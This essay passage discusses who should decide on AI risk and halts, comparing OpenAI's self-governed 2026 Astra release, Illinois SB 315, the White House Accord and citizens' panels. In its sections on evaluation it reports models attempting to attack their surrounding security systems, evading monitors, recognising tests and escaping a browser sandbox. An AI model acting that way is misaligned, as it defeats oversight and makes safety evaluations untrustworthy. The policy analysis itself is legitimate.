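People who expect rapid progress may object that any vote or panel will finish after the danger has arrived. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI systems fully automate AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which takes the same side in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that governments shouldn't prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. Procedures do take time. In Cambridge, about seven months passed between the first moratorium and the final ordinance, and the French climate convention began two years before the law that drew on it.

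Whether seven months is too long depends on the risk they disagree about. If we spread each estimate evenly over ten years, Ines should expect about a 1.2% chance of catastrophe during those months, and Omar about 0.006%. So she would want training to stop while the committee deliberated, and he would see no need for that.

When the *AI 2027* team wrote the joint article in late 2025, their median dates for AI that could do virtually everything as well as top human experts were 2030, 2033 and 2035. So even they thought there would probably be time for a procedure as long as Cambridge's, if it started soon. But a median date implies an even chance that such AI arrives earlier, and a legislature that waits for clear signs of acceleration may have only weeks to act.

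The objection is therefore a strong argument against starting late, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to experts. Experts who put the risk at 20% and 0.1% won't reach a joint decision any faster without a vote. One person with the power to act would be faster, but in the example of the five developers, one person makes the mistake 20% of the time and a majority of five makes it only 6% of the time.

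Cambridge's council dealt with the problem by stopping the riskier experiments first and deliberating afterwards. A legislature could do the same with a short halt that ends automatically unless members renew it. A short halt sacrifices less than a long one, but it also removes less of the risk, so Omar may still think it is not worthwhile.

In an emergency, the law could let one official order a developer to suspend training immediately, but require a larger body to approve restarting it. If the official was wrong, the developer would lose some weeks of work. If a single official could also approve a release, one mistake might be permanent. Omar could reasonably ask for a limit on how long a suspension lasts before the larger body must vote. Otherwise, an official who is never blamed for stopping too much could issue repeated emergency suspensions that amount to the halt Omar voted against.

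## Which decisions about AI risk would move to a procedure, and who makes them now?

An emergency official, an auditor and a legislature might each make a different decision about the same AI system. The halt proposal involves measuring what the system can do, deciding how much risk is tolerable, and choosing whether the developer may proceed, must slow down or must stop. Ines and Omar's dispute affects some of these tasks more than others. They could accept the same test result and still disagree about whether it justifies a halt.

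At present an AI company usually makes all three decisions itself. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a well-documented case.

### Three decisions in one company

OpenAI rates its models under rules it wrote itself, the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then still in development (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). By 1 September it had decided that Astra was the first model to reach that level. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

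- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the training data had included material from the test, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

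OpenAI then judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on 3 September, limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. So one company measured the danger, defined the level that counted as critical, and decided the remaining risk was acceptable.

OpenAI took some care over this. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also admits that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, which a company interested only in sales would probably have left out. But being careful doesn't answer Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss. The people whose hospitals or banks an attacker might reach had no part in deciding how much risk was acceptable.

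The arrangement was much the same in late 2026. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both Critical for cyber capability. Astra was also its first public release to reach the High level for helping to improve AI systems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two bodies within the organisation that makes the models. A safety advisory group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

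### Measuring what a system can do

The case for deciding by vote is weakest for measurement, because Peter's conditions for expert authority are easier to meet there than for the halt as a whole.

The criteria conflict over which specialists should do the measuring, since OpenAI's staff know Astra best but have the largest stake in the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research.

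Good test results are limited evidence of safety, even when the testers are independent. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model that passed, say, 100 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to, and it showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results less reassuring. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praises OpenAI for admitting how capable the model is but expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time.

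These doubts weaken the case for deferring to specialists about what Astra would do outside a test. But voters would rely on the same tests, so the doubts are no reason to ask them instead. Better tests would help more, as would testers whom the developer can't choose or dismiss.

Some of the disagreement over measurement is about what words mean. In an assessment by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved, as Infobae reports. Someone who read the term "well-protected" in the definition of the Critical level very strictly might say that the model had not reached that level. OpenAI took the more cautious reading. Whoever applies such a definition has some influence over how much risk society takes, even if their job is only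 to measure.

### Setting the tolerable risk

Experts have a much weaker claim to decide how much risk is tolerable. The agency's two scientists agreed about the risk but disagreed about whether to stop the system, and nothing in computer science could show which was right. Collins and colleagues would treat the question as political, and Peter would leave it to citizens.

A vote on how much risk to accept is also easier to defend than a vote on whether a system would escape control. Citizens voting on acceptable risk are mainly stating what they want, so Kappel's worry that majorities may be wrong about the facts applies less.

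Suppose a legislature decides that no AI system may carry more than a 0.2% risk of catastrophe. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so specialists have to translate the limit into something they can test, such as whether the system can copy itself and avoid shutdown. One specialist may think a system with those abilities carries a 20% risk, while another may think the risk is much less than 0.2%. Applying the limit therefore reopens the factual dispute that the legislature avoided when it chose the limit. It would be more honest for the legislature to vote on the testable standard too, after hearing how much specialists disagree about what the standard implies about risk.

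For now, companies set most of these limits and can change them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework as Astra approached the Critical level. OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. In choosing how much computing to use for monitoring, a company also decides how much risk to leave in place.

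When President Trump ordered a review scheme for advanced models in June, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said safety frameworks should continue to be developed "through democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise", as Fortune (2026) reports. Collins and colleagues recommend a similar division of work, but a framework that a company writes and revises for itself doesn't follow it.

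### Illinois requires outside audits

On all the views compared so far, a political procedure should decide whether AI development proceeds, slows down or halts, at least while experts remain divided. Legislatures have mostly left that decision to developers and regulated related matters.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had laws on large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an independent third party to audit a developer's compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers must also adopt a safety framework, publish reports and tell state regulators about critical incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the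 change as a move away from relying only on developers' own reports.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), so in December 2026 no developer had to comply with it yet.

An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defined catastrophic risk to include a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. That threshold is far below the mass death that Ines fears, and close to the point at which the Forecasting Research Institute starts counting "major harm events". The legislature therefore decided what kind of harm matters, but somebody still has to decide how likely the harm must be, because "material" doesn't specify a probability.

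An auditor can report that a developer broke the rules in its framework, but a compliance audit doesn't settle whether those rules allow too much. The act mainly moves part of the checking outside the company, and much less of the decision about whether to proceed. Checking is also where the criteria most strongly support using independent specialists.

The act also reserves the regulation of AI to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A city in Illinois could still ask residents to study AI, but it couldn't pass their conclusions into law. Cambridge's council had that power when the city's citizens' board made recommendations on DNA research.

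### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of other large technology companies, including Microsoft, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

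In December the Accord was still mostly a list of what the companies intended to do. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aimed to have their board committees review compliance by the same date (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

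The Accord doesn't specify who may serve as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, imagines an evaluator that helped design a company's controls, agrees to examine only some of them and then issues a favourable report. The company could say it had kept its promise. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment, so she would benefit from stricter qualifications, but readers can check her point against the Accord's text. California has since passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

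The table shows who makes each decision under the three arrangements.

| | Measuring capability | Setting tolerable risk | Choosing whether to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release of Astra | OpenAI, with some tests by outsiders | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of its compliance | The legislature defines the harm, and the developer adopts a framework | The developer |
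| White House Accord | The developer, with an outside auditor it hires | The developer | The developer, with oversight by a committee of its own board |

The Sanders and Casar bill would change the last column by requiring developers to seek government authorisation. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say includes third-party evaluation and many of the Accord's other principles.

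Another weakness of a voluntary joint slowdown is that an agreement between competitors to hold back can look like a cartel. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to "pace" AI development. If a legislature ordered all developers to stop, they wouldn't need a private agreement.

### What happens if the experts never agree?

The Superintelligence Statement, a public appeal from October 2025, calls for both scientific consensus and public support before anyone builds superintelligence. If experts never agree, public support alone would not meet these conditions.

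A developer would then never get permission, however many citizens wanted the technology. If consensus means the agreement of 95% of the relevant experts, 6% could maintain the ban forever. Ines might accept that, because she thinks a serious minority warning should be enough to stop a technology that could kill everyone. Omar could answer that the rule lets a few specialists overrule the public for as long as they remain worried, which is much more authority than Peter would give divided experts.

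Requiring either consensus or public support would remove the specialists' veto, but it would let a majority approve a system that most specialists thought was dangerous. A procedure could instead require consensus only on narrower claims, such as whether a safety test works, and leave the rest to a vote. Specialists could still block a worthless test, but their disagreement about the overall risk wouldn't decide the policy.

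"Public support" also needs a definition, because a poll, a referendum and an act of Congress could give different results. Only the last two could bind a developer, if the law gave them that force.

Companies have offered a different way to slow down. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI says it is pacing development and will hold back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This approach doesn't require experts to agree, so it can't accidentally become a permanent ban. But the delay ends when the company decides it has met its standards, and people who think those standards are too low have no vote on them.

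A legislature could avoid both problems by setting the standard itself and fixing a date to vote on it again. If the experts still disagreed on that date, legislators would have to defend another period of restriction or permission to the people who bear the consequences.

### Who people think should manage the risk

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked 400 registered voters in the United States and 120 AI experts, "In your opinion, who should manage risks from advanced AI?" More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. Voters were warier than experts of leaving these risks to national governments.

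The answers predate the incidents and laws of 2026, and opinion may have changed a lot since. The expert sample was also unusual. The researchers emailed about 8,000 authors from three leading machine-learning conferences and offered a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, but only about 1.5% took part.

The survey's wording limits what we can conclude from it. "Manage" could mean measuring a danger, deciding how much of it to accept, or ordering a company to stop, and a person might want a different body for each. The survey counted treaties and non-governmental organisations as one answer, although a treaty binds governments and a non-governmental organisation usually has no power over anyone. The question named institutions, so the answers don't show whether people would prefer a referendum to a court.

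On a second question, about pace, voters were more likely to want slower development, while experts were more likely to want to maintain the pace or speed it up. Voters also thought existential risks more likely than the experts did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmed. The choice between asking these experts and asking the public would therefore probably have affected the policy in 2024, even though the two groups largely agreed about who should be in charge.

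### Dividing the work

Most workable designs would divide the decision among several bodies. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale of how much power a democratic process has over decisions that a company or government could otherwise make alone. The last column applies this scale to the halt proposal, with a citizens' panel advising a government.

| Level | What the process does | The halt proposal |
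|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The government decides alone |
| L1 | It informs the decision | The panel recommends, and the government interprets the advice as it likes |
| L2 | It writes a decision that takes effect by default | The panel's rules apply unless the government uses a fixed procedure to amend or veto them |
| L3 | It makes a binding decision | The government can't veto the panel's rules |
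| L4 | It starts automatically and binds | A panel meets whenever an audit finds a specified ability |
| L5 | It also controls when and how such processes happen | Panels and other democratic bodies decide what should trigger a new vote |

An organiser may not deliver the level it promises. The French President's promise to the climate convention sounded like at least L2, but the government treated many of the convention's proposals as advice.

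Giving a panel more power isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a society may bind itself to a poor decision if the process leaves participants uninformed or can't withstand manipulation. Ter-Minassian reports that activists lobbied members of the French convention near the building where it met. A panel that could stop the training of a valuable AI system would attract much more pressure, so it would need stronger protection before its decisions became binding.

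One body can use different levels for different questions. For the halt, specialists might measure AI systems' abilities without a vote, a citizens' panel might advise on tolerable risk at L1 or L2, and the elected legislature might keep the final choice. Members could also have a binding decision expire after two years or once a system passes an agreed test.

Experts could help such a legislature without pretending to agree. An average of their estimates would be a poor summary, because neither Ines nor Omar believes the risk is 10%. A report on the range of dissent would be more useful if it covered the question that decides the vote. In the example where a halt causes a loss of 1 and removes half the risk, that question is whether the risk exceeds 0.2%. The mixed group that Collins and colleagues propose could count the specialists who put the risk above and below that figure, and ask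 what evidence would change their minds.

The order in which the tolerable risk and the estimates are revealed also matters. Members who see the estimates first can pick whichever limit produces the policy they already wanted, and specialists who know the limit first can adjust their estimates to fall on whichever side of it they prefer. To prevent both, the clerk could collect the limit and the estimates in sealed envelopes and open them together. This would work better for a new question, such as how likely a particular system is to avoid shutdown, than for the overall risk of catastrophe, because the camps' estimates of that are already public.

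The federal government has begun a looser consultation. A group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force is to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, then report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027, 120 days after the group's creation on 4 October. The report would help Congress more if it explained where the specialists disagree and why. If the officials publish only a single agreed view, members won't be able to tell how much dissent it leaves out.

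### A national vote on a worldwide risk

Even a well-designed national procedure leaves out most of the people at risk. If an AI system escaped control in the United States, it could kill people in Kenya or Japan who can't vote for Congress. The argument that Ines should accept defeat because she had an equal say doesn't apply to them.

A national legislature may also weigh the danger differently. In the earlier example, a catastrophe counted as a loss of 1,000, and a halt costing 1 was worthwhile if the risk was above 0.2%. Suppose the legislature represents 4% of the world's population, roughly the share of the United States, and counts only the losses of its own citizens. A catastrophe then counts as 40. If the country pays the whole cost of the halt, the risk needed to justify it becomes

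1 / (0.5 × 40) = 5%

A combined estimate of 1.6% would therefore justify the halt if the legislature counted everyone, but not if it counted only its own citizens. This difference disappears if foreigners' share of the losses from the halt matches their share of the harm from a catastrophe, for instance because they would also wait longer for new medicines. So the country where the developers work, which stands to lose the most jobs and revenue, may have the strongest reason to allow too much risk.

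It may also achieve less by acting alone. If foreign developers continue the work and bring back half of the risk that a halt would have removed, the necessary level of risk doubles again, to 10%.

The United Nations scientific panel on AI could report the range of expert opinion to every government. Legislatures would then at least start from the same account of what is in dispute, and it would be harder for a country to choose only the experts who suited its industry. But such scientific advice is no more than L1 on the scale above, and people in Kenya would still have no say in whether an American company trained a system.

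A treaty could bind developers in every country that joined it, and the 2024 respondents seem to have wanted something like this. But governments that put the danger at 0.12% have little reason to join, and a developer who wanted to escape a halt would have a strong incentive to move to one of those countries.
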